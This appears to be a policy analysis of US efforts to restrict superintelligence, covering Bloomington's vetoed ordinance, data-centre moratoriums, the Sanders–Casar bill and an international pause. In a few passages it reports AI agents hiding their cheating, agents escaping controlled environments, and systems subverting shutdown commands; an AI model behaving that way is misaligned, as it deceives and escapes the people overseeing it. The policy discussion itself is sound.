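Cate, the Indiana University law professor, called the measure "a pointless ordinance: well intentioned, but likely to accomplish virtually nothing". He compared it to a drug law that banned drugs that are "too strong" without explaining what that meant. The comparison is a good one because drug laws usually list the substances they ban, so a laboratory can identify them, and nobody has an equivalent list for superintelligence.

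He also said AI had become hard to notice in cars and communications. Indiana Public Media's report illustrates the confusion over terms that worries him. It opens by calling the measure a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the quoted definition covers only systems far beyond any human, so the ordinance was narrower than some of the mockery suggested. If it had banned AGI, and if Cate is right that AGI already exists, it might have outlawed ordinary products on the university's campus, including ChatGPT, which the university encourages its students and staff to use.

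Cate's wider complaint was that a small city had gone "out of its lane". He agreed that AI poses serious risks and needs regulation, but thought Bloomington should work on what it could control, such as a privacy ombudsman, cameras over the roads, and rules for the police and for officials who buy digital technology. He was too harsh in saying that the council had chosen the ordinance "rather than do any of that". On 14 October, three weeks before its superintelligence vote, the council had voted unanimously to ban automated licence plate readers and surveillance cameras whose footage could be shared with third parties (Indiana Public Media, *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers*, 2026). That ban applies to the city's own equipment, which officials can find and remove.

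A RedState article argued that existing powers were enough. The police can already investigate a business that uses AI to commit fraud, and the city already decides who can log in to the water plant's systems and what they may install. These powers are a sensible answer to ordinary crime and poor security, but they do not deal with a system that its developer cannot control.

### Thomson's reasons for the veto

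Thomson objected that the ordinance left open how the city would identify violations, what authority it had to regulate them, and what enforcement would require. She found the possible need to monitor private digital activity "especially troubling" after the city's recent work to strengthen protections against government surveillance. She was probably referring to the vote on cameras and licence plate readers. Isabel Piedmont-Smith, who co-sponsored that ban, had defended it as protection against a federal government that was infringing residents' rights.

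The objection about identification is the strongest of these, as the case of the accounting firm shows. The surveillance objection depends on how the city chose to enforce the law. If officials went looking for violations, they might have to inspect what software private businesses run. Section 2.90.040 also left them free to act only on complaints, as cities often do with noise, which would require no monitoring but would miss most violations. The council could have met part of Thomson's concern by writing a limit on monitoring into the ordinance instead of leaving the matter to whoever held office.

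The mayor had given similar reasons for an earlier veto. In June she rejected a measure to close Kirkwood Avenue to cars for part of each year, partly because it lacked an implementation plan and a cost analysis. Her veto of the superintelligence ordinance can therefore be explained without assuming she was hostile to AI regulation in particular. However, she also said she wanted to support Bloomington's "research and innovation economy", a concern that local business leaders had pressed on Rollo in 2023.

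### Whether the council could override her

An override takes six of the council's nine votes. The ordinance had passed with seven, so its supporters could lose one of those votes and still override the veto, even if both absent members voted no.

Rollo might not have wanted to attempt an override. Thomson said she had spoken with him and "appreciated his openness to revisions", and that she looked forward to continuing the work on clear, enforceable safeguards. He had also sided with her over the veto on Kirkwood Avenue. The B Square Bulletin reports that he voted for the closure in June but to sustain the veto in July, saying that he did not want to "just barrel through" and that the mayor's offer to work together was sincere. That override failed 4–4. Other members were less trusting, and Flaherty said that the mayor's earlier promises of collaboration had not produced results.

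State law also requires the council to vote on an override at its first regular or special meeting after the mayor's ten-day period for acting on the ordinance. If it does not, the veto stands and Rollo has to start again with a new ordinance. Local reports of the veto describe only the talks between Rollo and Thomson, so it is unclear whether the council attempted an override or whether Rollo has introduced a revised text.

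A revised ordinance could avoid some of the problems of proof by covering only systems that their developer or a national testing body had already classified as superintelligent, so the city would not have to judge their intelligence. It could also require companies to tell the city when they supply such a system to a local customer. Bloomington would then rely on other people's honesty and expertise, but its own staff could apply the rule.

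## Local limits on data centres and on the use of AI

Most local governments that have acted on AI have used powers they already had over land use and their own purchasing. This avoids Bloomington's problem of banning a technology nobody can yet identify. These limits are much easier to enforce, because an official can find a data centre and read its power capacity off a form. But few councils adopted the limits to slow AI, and so far the limits have barely slowed it.

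### How a data centre moratorium works

A developer needs permits to build a data centre, and a moratorium stops the city from granting them. In April 2026, news broke that four companies had approached Seattle's public electricity utility about building five large data centres. Together these could have drawn 369 megawatts, roughly a third of what the city uses on an average day, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Seattle passes moratorium on new data centers amid national backlash*. On 9 June the council voted 9–0 for a one-year moratorium.

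The City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026) bars officials from accepting, processing or approving applications to open or expand a data centre, or to convert a building into one. It applies to facilities that mainly house computers and process data, generally need uninterruptible power, and have a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA). That is about 20 megawatts, or the load of 16,000 homes, according to a Seattle Times opinion article against the measure, *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026). The council also ordered the permit office to make applicants state their electrical capacity.

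The moratorium lasts 365 days, but the council can end it early or extend it by six months at a time. Meanwhile, city departments must propose electricity and water rates that protect other customers. They must also propose zoning rules for a council vote by March 2027. The work plan does not cover the safety of AI models.

The most important exemption lets a data centre that is already operating expand by up to 20 MVA. The council wanted to leave room for smaller sites that serve hospitals, universities and emergency call centres. GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI* puts the number of existing sites at roughly 30. If all of them expanded by the full amount, they would add about 600 MVA, well over the demand of the five proposals that alarmed the city. That is unlikely to happen, but the exemption is still a large gap in a measure meant to protect the grid.

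Denver and Minneapolis had adopted similar pauses in May. *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2026) and *Minneapolis data center development pause approved by city council* (FOX 9, 2026) describe their terms.

| | Seattle | Denver | Minneapolis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2026 | 9 June | 18 May | 21 May |
| Length | 365 days | One year | Six months |
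| What stops | Applications to open, expand or convert | Zoning permits, site plans and amendments | Zoning approvals and building or demolition permits |
| What is exempt | Sites of 20 MVA or less; expansions of up to 20 MVA at operating sites | Telecommunications facilities; projects with permits | Downtown projects adding less than 350,000 square feet |

Denver's council passed its moratorium because of a data centre that CoreSite was building in Elyria-Swansea, a neighbourhood with a long history of air pollution. *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the moratorium came too late to stop that building but blocked two more that CoreSite had planned for the same campus. Council member Chris Hinds thought the timing ideal because nobody else had a proposal pending, Denverite reports. The lack of other proposals made the vote easier but left the moratorium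 with little else to stop.

### What follows a pause

Councils usually want a moratorium to give them time to write permanent rules, but they don't always manage to write them. In November, the Minneapolis council rejected a full ban by seven votes to six and then passed a compromise by the same margin. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council approves regulations for data centers* reports that the compromise would have confined data centres to existing downtown buildings, limited their size and let the council refuse individual projects.

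Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the rules, calling them "a de facto ban" and saying the city needed a strong commercial tax base, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis data center ordinance vetoed by mayor*. The council then voted 7–5 to override him, short of the nine votes it needed. The moratorium was due to end the next day, and council vice president Jamal Osman said the city had "no regulation on data centers", CBS News reported.

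Voters in Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, went much further in June 2026, approving a permanent ban on data centres by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The dispute began over a proposed 50-megawatt data centre, which its developer withdrew before the vote. The council had also banned data centres by ordinance, which a later council could have repealed. Governing reports that only another public vote can undo the new ban.

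Local governments can regulate land use only where state law gives them the power, and some developers have gone to court instead of waiting for a moratorium to end. Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium two weeks after adopting it, when a company sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally lack zoning powers. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026) describes that case and two others in North Carolina and California.

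### How far the limits have spread

There is no complete count of local data centre moratoriums. *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the National League of Cities had found at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a moratorium or ban, and that most had succeeded. Three of the bans were permanent. The league did not claim to have found every case, and a Georgia Tech tracker listed almost 40 local moratoriums in Georgia alone. By October the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted more than 300 nationwide.

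On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia, which tracks US elections, found a similar result for the year up to 4 November, with voters favouring tighter control in 46 of 47 measures. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

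Many of these votes were for caps, typically at 25 megawatts, or for pauses of around 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates the votes by describing them as bans on construction or halts to all planned facilities. Some were severe, however, such as a Kansas measure that places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

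Within days of the election, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027, and Boise, Idaho, adopted one although it had no applications for the "mega data centers" it wanted to keep out.

States have moved more slowly. By 2 June, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to ban data centre development, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. Broadband Breakfast's *Minneapolis Approves Six Month Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026) reports that Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a moratorium because it did not exempt a project in Jay, a town that had lost its mill.

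On 14 July, New York became the first state with a moratorium on data centres. Its legislature had passed a one-year halt for data centres above 20 megawatts, but Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued an executive order that stops only discretionary environmental permits for those above 50 megawatts. In Texas, the environmental regulator stopped issuing data centre permits in September and resumed on 17 November, two weeks after Governor Greg Abbott lost his bid for re-election. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause from 19 January, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

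### Why people want them

Most supporters worry about living near a data centre or paying for its electricity. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Capital B that people brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time". Polls also find worries about the environment and about large companies building close to homes, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. In Memphis, Black-led groups challenged pollution from a data centre owned by Musk's company xAI, and campaigners elsewhere have adopted their argument that such sites too often go to communities of color.

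The official reasons are similar. Seattle's council listed electricity, water, emissions, noise, heat and utility costs, and mentioned AI only as a growing industry that may need more server capacity. *Resolution Urging Administration to Implement a Moratorium on Data Centers* (Whitaker, 2026), a draft for Detroit's council, called for a two-year pause to study the grid, water, noise and land use.

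A minority want to slow AI itself. All 52 people who spoke about the moratorium at Seattle's meeting supported it, and some blamed AI for job losses and inequality. Council member Debora Juarez said that if she could, she would order "a complete stop of AI and data centers". In Denver, council member Sarah Parady said that stopping massive data centres "might cut off the hypercharged growth of AI — that would be fine with me". The local reports of the two debates do not mention extinction.

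These motives affect how long the support would last. A company could satisfy many objectors by paying for its own power lines, recycling its cooling water and building away from homes, and its data centre would be just as useful for training a frontier model. Angela Huffman, who organised against data centres in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she does not oppose AI, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Campaigners who fear superintelligence can count on people like her to oppose a particular site, but not necessarily to support a ban on AI.

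### Whether they slow frontier development

The five data centres proposed in Seattle would have averaged about 74 megawatts each. Together they would have had about two-fifths of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranked in September 2026 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Seattle's moratorium would stop a site as large as Colossus 2, but the biggest companies were already building elsewhere. GeekWire reports that Amazon's data centres in the region are clustered in Oregon and that Microsoft's Washington sites are in Quincy, a small town with cheap hydropower.

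The national effect also looks small. SemiAnalysis examined projects in areas with moratoriums and found that only three, with about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned there, were likely to be late. In most cases the moratorium did not cover the project's site or permit, or was not in force when it would have mattered. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares the 2.3 gigawatts with the 38 that SemiAnalysis expects to open across the country in 2027, of which they equal about 6 percent.

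That audit left out the Texas pause and came before the November votes. Rystad Energy, an energy research firm, made its forecast after the votes and still expects only modest delays. If Hinojosa's pause lasts until September 2027, it would delay about 3 of the 121 gigawatts that Rystad expects nationwide between 2027 and 2030. If the pauses continued for another year, more than 10 gigawatts would be delayed, though most of that would still open by the end of 2030.

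Shortages are a bigger obstacle to data centres than local limits. The bank Goldman Sachs expects only about half of the AI computing capacity scheduled up to 2028 to open on time, because building materials, chips and electricity are scarce (Goldman 2026, *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*). A moratorium may add no delay if the developer is still waiting for transformers when it ends.

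These forecasts could miss some of the effect because they count only projects that developers have announced, not those they never propose. Several companies dropped their plans for Seattle once the controversy began, but a company that gives up on one city can look for another. S&P Global published a warning that broad moratoriums push projects towards places with more predictable rules. Relocation helps residents worried about noise but does not address concerns about extinction, because a model trained in Quincy is as dangerous as the same model trained in Seattle.

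Relocation becomes harder as more places refuse data centres. Hillsboro, a technology hub near Portland, has adopted its own moratorium, so a developer leaving Seattle has one fewer option in Oregon. A company short of new capacity could still prioritise training over customers on its existing chips, so frontier training might be the last activity to slow.

The permanent rules may matter more than the pauses. From January, Virginia will require large data centres to commit to 14 years of grid use and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $150 million for a 100-megawatt site. Rystad thinks such rules will mainly deter speculative projects. The richest AI companies can afford the collateral and might benefit if weaker competitors left the queue for power.

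The national halt that Sanders proposed in March, and that Ocasio-Cortez introduced in the House on 24 June, would prevent data centre projects from moving elsewhere in the United States. Unlike the local pauses, it would last until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI, so cheaper electricity would not be enough to end it.

### Limits on using AI

The New York City Council is considering bills on AI systems themselves. One bill would require third-party validation of some systems before companies could deploy them in the city, and would let people harmed by AI sue developers in certain circumstances, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Another would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay. The council is also discussing a "kill switch" to shut down rogue systems.

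Validation would avoid one of the main weaknesses of Bloomington's ordinance, because New York could ask for a validator's report instead of testing a system's intelligence itself. Somebody would still have to decide what the validator should look for. New York is also a far more valuable market than Bloomington, so companies would have a stronger reason to comply than to leave. At the hearing on 5 October, Coxon said that kill switches might help in the short term but that "we need some kind of slowdown on the frontier model development". Like Rollo, Council speaker Julie Menin hopes that a local law will prompt the federal government to act.

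Portland's proposal relies on the city's control over its own software and contracts. Owendoff (2026), who opposes it, writes that it would freeze the city's adoption of AI until December 2027. The freeze would cover upgrades, contract renewals and free software agreements unless the council granted an exemption. Council President Jamie Dunphy wants safeguards in the city code before the city adopts more AI. Owendoff replies that Portland already has an AI review team and a steering committee, and that a freeze could delay useful tools, such as one that helps staff check plans for simple houses.

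The dispute he describes is about privacy, police use and how well the city works, not superintelligence. Portland could enforce the freeze without inspecting private companies, because the freeze would cover only the city's own staff and contracts. AI developers would lose some business from one city government, but Portland's residents and companies could keep using the same products.

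## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which seeks to stop superintelligence nationwide. Axios described Sanders at the time as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The full text followed three weeks later as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

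The bill's temporary pause would affect companies sooner than its permanent ban, because the pause covers models they are training now.

### How the sponsors define superintelligence

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Sanders and Casar's first summary included systems that could match or exceed human performance, though on the same day the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders wrote of systems that "surpass human intelligence". By 23 September they had settled on "exceeds", in a press release carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill text has much the same definition, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

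| Wording | Test of ability | Test of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or a developer could easily modify it to do so | Could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government |
| Press release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Could overthrow governments, or has abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
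| Bill as introduced, according to Stan | Beats people in most domains or tasks | Could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

A system has to meet only one of the two tests. The change from "match" to "exceed" matters because "match" covered AGI, and OpenAI's president had said that Astra might already be AGI. If Congress had enacted the summary's wording and a court had ruled that Astra was AGI, OpenAI would have been selling a banned product, and federal officials would have had to supervise its destruction.

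"Most domains" is also harder to satisfy than "a broad range". A model that beat people at law, mathematics, medicine and programming would have a broad range of abilities, but those four fields are far from most of what people do. The new test is still easier to meet than the usual one, which requires a *great* advantage at *nearly all* tasks. The sponsors' summaries also don't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best specialist in each field.

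Casar has used a looser definition in public. In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he describes superintelligence as AI that goes beyond people's capabilities "to control it or turn it off". This definition depends on whether people can control a system rather than on how intelligent it is. It might therefore include a fairly simple program that copied itself faster than anyone could delete it, and it would exclude a highly intelligent system that always shut down when told to.

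Ganglani (2026), a software engineer and blogger, worries about the bill's test of danger. In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he says he thinks a narrow model that could design a pathogen would arguably count as superintelligent. The wording Stan reports makes this unlikely, because the system would have to be able to plan *and carry out* the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and designing a pathogen is only one step in that. But the model could still fall under the part of the bill that deals with precursors.

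### Systems that might lead to superintelligence

According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify their own functions. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, and The Standard mentions restrictions, rather than a ban, on systems that could help create superintelligence.

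The difference matters because some existing systems may already have one of these characteristics. In July, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating, which closely resembles deception. If a single characteristic were enough for a ban, the bill could outlaw products already on sale. But the sponsors seem to expect that developers could repair some dangerous systems, since they want federal officials to supervise the removal of abilities such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks.

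Casar also stressed that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the September press release, he described the target as the capacity for AI "to develop new AI instead of humans". Read strictly, this description would not cover Anthropic's work in mid-2026, when its models wrote most of its code but people still chose the research problems.

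Ganglani objects that self-improvement has no clear starting point. Even automated hyperparameter search, in which a program tries many training settings and keeps the best, is a weak form of self-improvement. Developers have used such tools for years, so a rule that included them would cover most of machine learning. A rule that applied only once people contributed nothing to the improvements would be much clearer, but by then the process Rollo and others fear would already be under way.

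### What would happen to a laboratory on the first day

The pause uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a simpler test than the ban's. The House bill counts integer operations, which use whole numbers, as well as floating-point ones, so developers could not report a lower total by doing part of the training in whole numbers. The pause would start as soon as the bill became law. It would bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, or deploying one they had not yet released.

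Suppose that on that day a laboratory has five models at different stages.

| Model | Compute used so far | What the laboratory could still do | What it would have to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale | 5 × 10²⁵ | Run it and sell access | Modifying or fine-tuning it |
| Finished but unreleased | 10²⁶ | Store it | Modifying, fine-tuning or deploying it |
| In training, above the threshold | 3 × 10²⁵ | Keep a copy of the unfinished model | Training it |
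| In training, below the threshold | 8 × 10²⁴ | Train it up to 10²⁵, on a literal reading | Training it any further |
| Small model on sale | 10²⁴ | Carry on as before | Nothing, unless the ban or the rules on precursors applied |

Customers would notice little at first, and Tom's Guide tells users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that they have no immediate reason to worry about losing access. However, laboratories could no longer improve the models already in use. If someone found a jailbreak, engineers could add a filter around the model, but retraining it to refuse the request would be fine-tuning. Reports on the bill mention no exemption for safety repairs. Without one, the pause would leave flawed models in service and block one of the main ways of fixing them.

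The finished but unreleased model raises the question of what counts as deployment. Developers often use a new model internally, including for AI research, before they sell it. If only public release counted, the laboratory could keep using its most capable model to plan the next one. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal exercise, so a pause that exempted internal use would not address a risk the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill.

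The outcome for the model just below the threshold depends heavily on timing. With ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the laboratory could add the remaining 2 × 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days. It would then have to stop, and the model might be poor because developers usually plan the whole training schedule around a final size. A court might instead decide that the pause covered any run the developer had planned to take past the threshold.

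Laboratories would also know about the law in advance, because Congress takes weeks or months to pass a bill. Since the law would ban only models released after enactment, laboratories would have a strong incentive to release finished models early, perhaps with less testing. Congress could remove that incentive by applying the pause to any model released after an earlier date, such as the day the sponsors introduced the bill.

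### What would end the pause

The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A new department can open quickly if it takes over existing offices. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed most of its 22 agencies on 1 March 2003, about three months after President George W. Bush signed the law that created it. An AI department would have to hire many of its specialists from the companies it would regulate. Ordinary federal salaries stop at roughly $200,000, and leading AI researchers can earn many times that.

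"Fully staffed" is also a strange condition, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies. If a court took the phrase literally, one empty post could prolong the pause. It would make more sense to require the department to have a confirmed secretary and enough qualified staff to review models.

A president who opposed the law could weaken it through the choice of secretary. The president's nominee could quickly open a small department with lenient rules, ending the pause within months. The secretary could also raise the compute threshold at its yearly adjustment, exempting some systems from the rules. The length of the pause would therefore depend at least as much on who ran the department as on how difficult the safety work was.

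### What the department would do

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, the company would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. An advisory board of AI experts would give the department scientific and technical advice.

The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use. This monitoring could matter more than the final approval, because a system can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. If inspectors found a dangerous system, the department could order the company to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide.

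Disconnecting a system is straightforward if the company holds the only copy. Removing one ability, such as hacking, is harder because no single part of a model contains the knowledge behind it. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, but the knowledge often remains and a jailbreak can recover it. The department would have to decide how much evidence of removal was enough.

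None of these orders would work well on a model whose weights people could download. The department could tell the developer to stop distributing it, but copies would remain on computers around the world.

### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

Tom's Guide reports that company decision-makers and people acting outside any company could face fines and up to 20 years in prison for recklessly violating the law. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. An executive who ordered a training run after her staff warned that it would probably produce a superintelligence could face these penalties even if she hoped it wouldn't. The Standard reports that other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, which might apply to employees who carried out such an order.

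The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law sets a maximum of 20 years for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, but a minimum of 25 years for unlawfully making an atomic weapon, so the bill is more lenient than its closest equivalent.

Companies that violated the act could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. They could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. By comparison, the top fine under the European Union's AI Act is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

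Dissolution would be a plausible penalty for a company that makes little except AI. Dissolving Google, however, would also end a search engine, an email service and maps that billions of people use. Judges might be reluctant to order that, and companies would know of their reluctance. Withdrawing a company's AI charter would be a more believable threat because the rest of the business could continue.

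### Why supporters want the bill

Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Casar says advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" and that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. He also expects AI to produce medical breakthroughs and says the bill would not pause all AI development.

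The sponsors' best argument for the bill is that it would make the companies keep their promises. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if they could not operate a system safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors claimed on 3 September that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to honour these promises. That was too harsh, given the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, but the bill would stop companies from deciding for themselves when to resume.

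Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said, speaking for himself and not the company, that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support doesn't show how many of their colleagues would also accept a legal ban.

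### China, cost and other objections

The most common objection is that the United States would stop while China continued. Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders responds that Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Gorbachev despite strongly opposing communism.

The example supports negotiation better than it supports this bill. Reagan negotiated before dismantling American missiles, whereas the pause would begin at once, whether or not China agreed to anything. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements and use export controls, but the pause would not depend on the success of either. On the other hand, a country with a large lead can lose some time without falling behind. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If he is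 right, a pause of several months would be much less dangerous for American competitiveness than one of several years.

Some people who worry about superintelligence think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Earlier in September he had called for Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable agreement, which suggests he would prefer that both countries stop together.

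Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagrees with the sponsors more fundamentally. In an August essay, he argued that the best way to avoid the dangers of superintelligence is to "distribute it widely" and let everyone direct it, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. Wide distribution could prevent a single company or government from holding all the power. But it would work only if people can direct such a system, which the sponsors doubt, and it would also give the system to anyone who wanted to make a weapon.

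The sponsors' summaries give no cost for creating a department, but even $1 billion a year would be small beside the hundreds of billions companies are investing in AI. The pause itself would probably cost far more, since companies would own chips they could not use for their most valuable training runs. They could use some of those chips to serve more customers, but only with models they could no longer improve.

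### The administration's position

Executive Order 14409 takes almost the opposite approach to the bill. According to The Standard, the Trump administration uses the order to reject "overly burdensome" regulation and rule out compulsory licensing before companies release new models, although the order includes measures on national security risks. The charter and the approval before release would both be forms of compulsory licensing. An executive order only directs the government's own agencies, so it could not stop Congress from creating such a system, but it shows that the president would probably veto one.

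In June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Under a voluntary process, a company can decline to take part, or it can release its model even if officials test it and warn the company about it.

Trump stated his opposition more bluntly at the United Nations on 22 September, the day before Sanders introduced the bill. He said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He also said that government documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Common Dreams notes that he seemed unaware that the word already had a specific meaning. If federal agencies follow his instruction, they could use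 the term for an ordinary chatbot, while the bill would use it for technology that companies would be put out of business for building.

### Milder bills, and proposals abroad

Members of Congress had already proposed weaker versions of several parts of the bill. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), which would make the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI. Developers would have to give the government information about a system's training and design, and nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying. The version on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, 400 times Bloomington's.

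That bill has two advantages over the Sanders–Casar bill. It has a sponsor from each party, and its evaluation programme would be part of an existing department and would have to start work within 90 days. But it would let training continue in the meantime, so it would not satisfy anyone who thinks the danger begins before release.

An AI department has also been proposed in the House before. AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists a bill from 15 June 2026 that would have created one. The bill had no co-sponsors.

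Legislators in other countries have also proposed new AI regulators and criminal penalties, without going as far as a ban. Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a bill in the British House of Lords in March 2025 to set up an AI authority, which would coordinate existing regulators but not pause development. Canada's government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, with prison terms of up to just under five years for the most serious offences, including making a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

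### Prospects in the next Congress

The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee in November. The Los Angeles Times reports that Republicans controlled both chambers and that Congress had struggled to agree on far less sweeping AI laws.

ExecutiveGov reports that in September a bipartisan group of ten House members urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments. Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans, including Steve Bannon. But shared concern about AI does not necessarily mean support for a ban, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is closer to what members of both parties have already sponsored.

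In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wrote on X that the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1" should be a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar had said in September that the bill should be one of the Democrats' first priorities if they retook Congress in the midterm elections.

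The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again. A Democratic majority in either chamber could give it a committee hearing, and a Democratic majority in the House could pass it there. In the Senate, however, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority prevent a vote. Trump could then veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. Until his term ends in January 2029, the ban can become law only if he changes his mind or many Republicans vote against him.

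## Proposals for an international agreement

The objection that a national ban would hand the lead to China has support in the Trump administration. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

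Scher and colleagues largely accept the objection that a country pausing alone would be overtaken by others. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause that covered only the United States and China might last a couple of years before a developer somewhere else caught up. They therefore want the two countries to stop together and then bring in everyone else. Whether either government would want that depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is.

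### When each side would rather stop

Suppose that two equally matched countries each choose between building superintelligence and stopping. A country that builds it alone gains 10 points, and its rival loses 10. If both build it, neither gains an advantage. In a catastrophe, both lose 100 points, whoever caused it. A catastrophe is more likely if both are building, because they take fewer precautions in order to win. The numbers are invented to show how the choice changes with the danger. The table gives the average result for one country.

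| Danger | Chance of catastrophe | Both stop | Build alone | Stop alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% with one builder, 2% with two | 0 | 9 | −11 | −2 |
| Large | 20% with one builder, 25% with two | 0 | −10 | −30 | −25 |
| Large, and much worse in a race | 20% with one builder, 40% with two | 0 | −10 | −30 | −40 |

If the danger is small, each country does better by building, whether or not its rival builds. Both therefore build and score −2, although both would have scored 0 by stopping. A promise to stop would not hold, because a country that broke it would gain 9 points. An agreement would need a way to detect cheating and a penalty of more than 9 points.

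If the danger is large, a government that expects its rival to stop also wants to stop, since 0 is better than −10. But if it expects its rival to build, it would rather build too, since −25 is better than −30. Neither side wants to cheat, yet each might build out of fear that the other will. Proof that the rival has stopped is most useful in this case, and it need not be perfect. With these numbers, a government should stop once it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival has stopped. If the risks were 12 and 17 percent instead, it would need to be about 71 percent sure.

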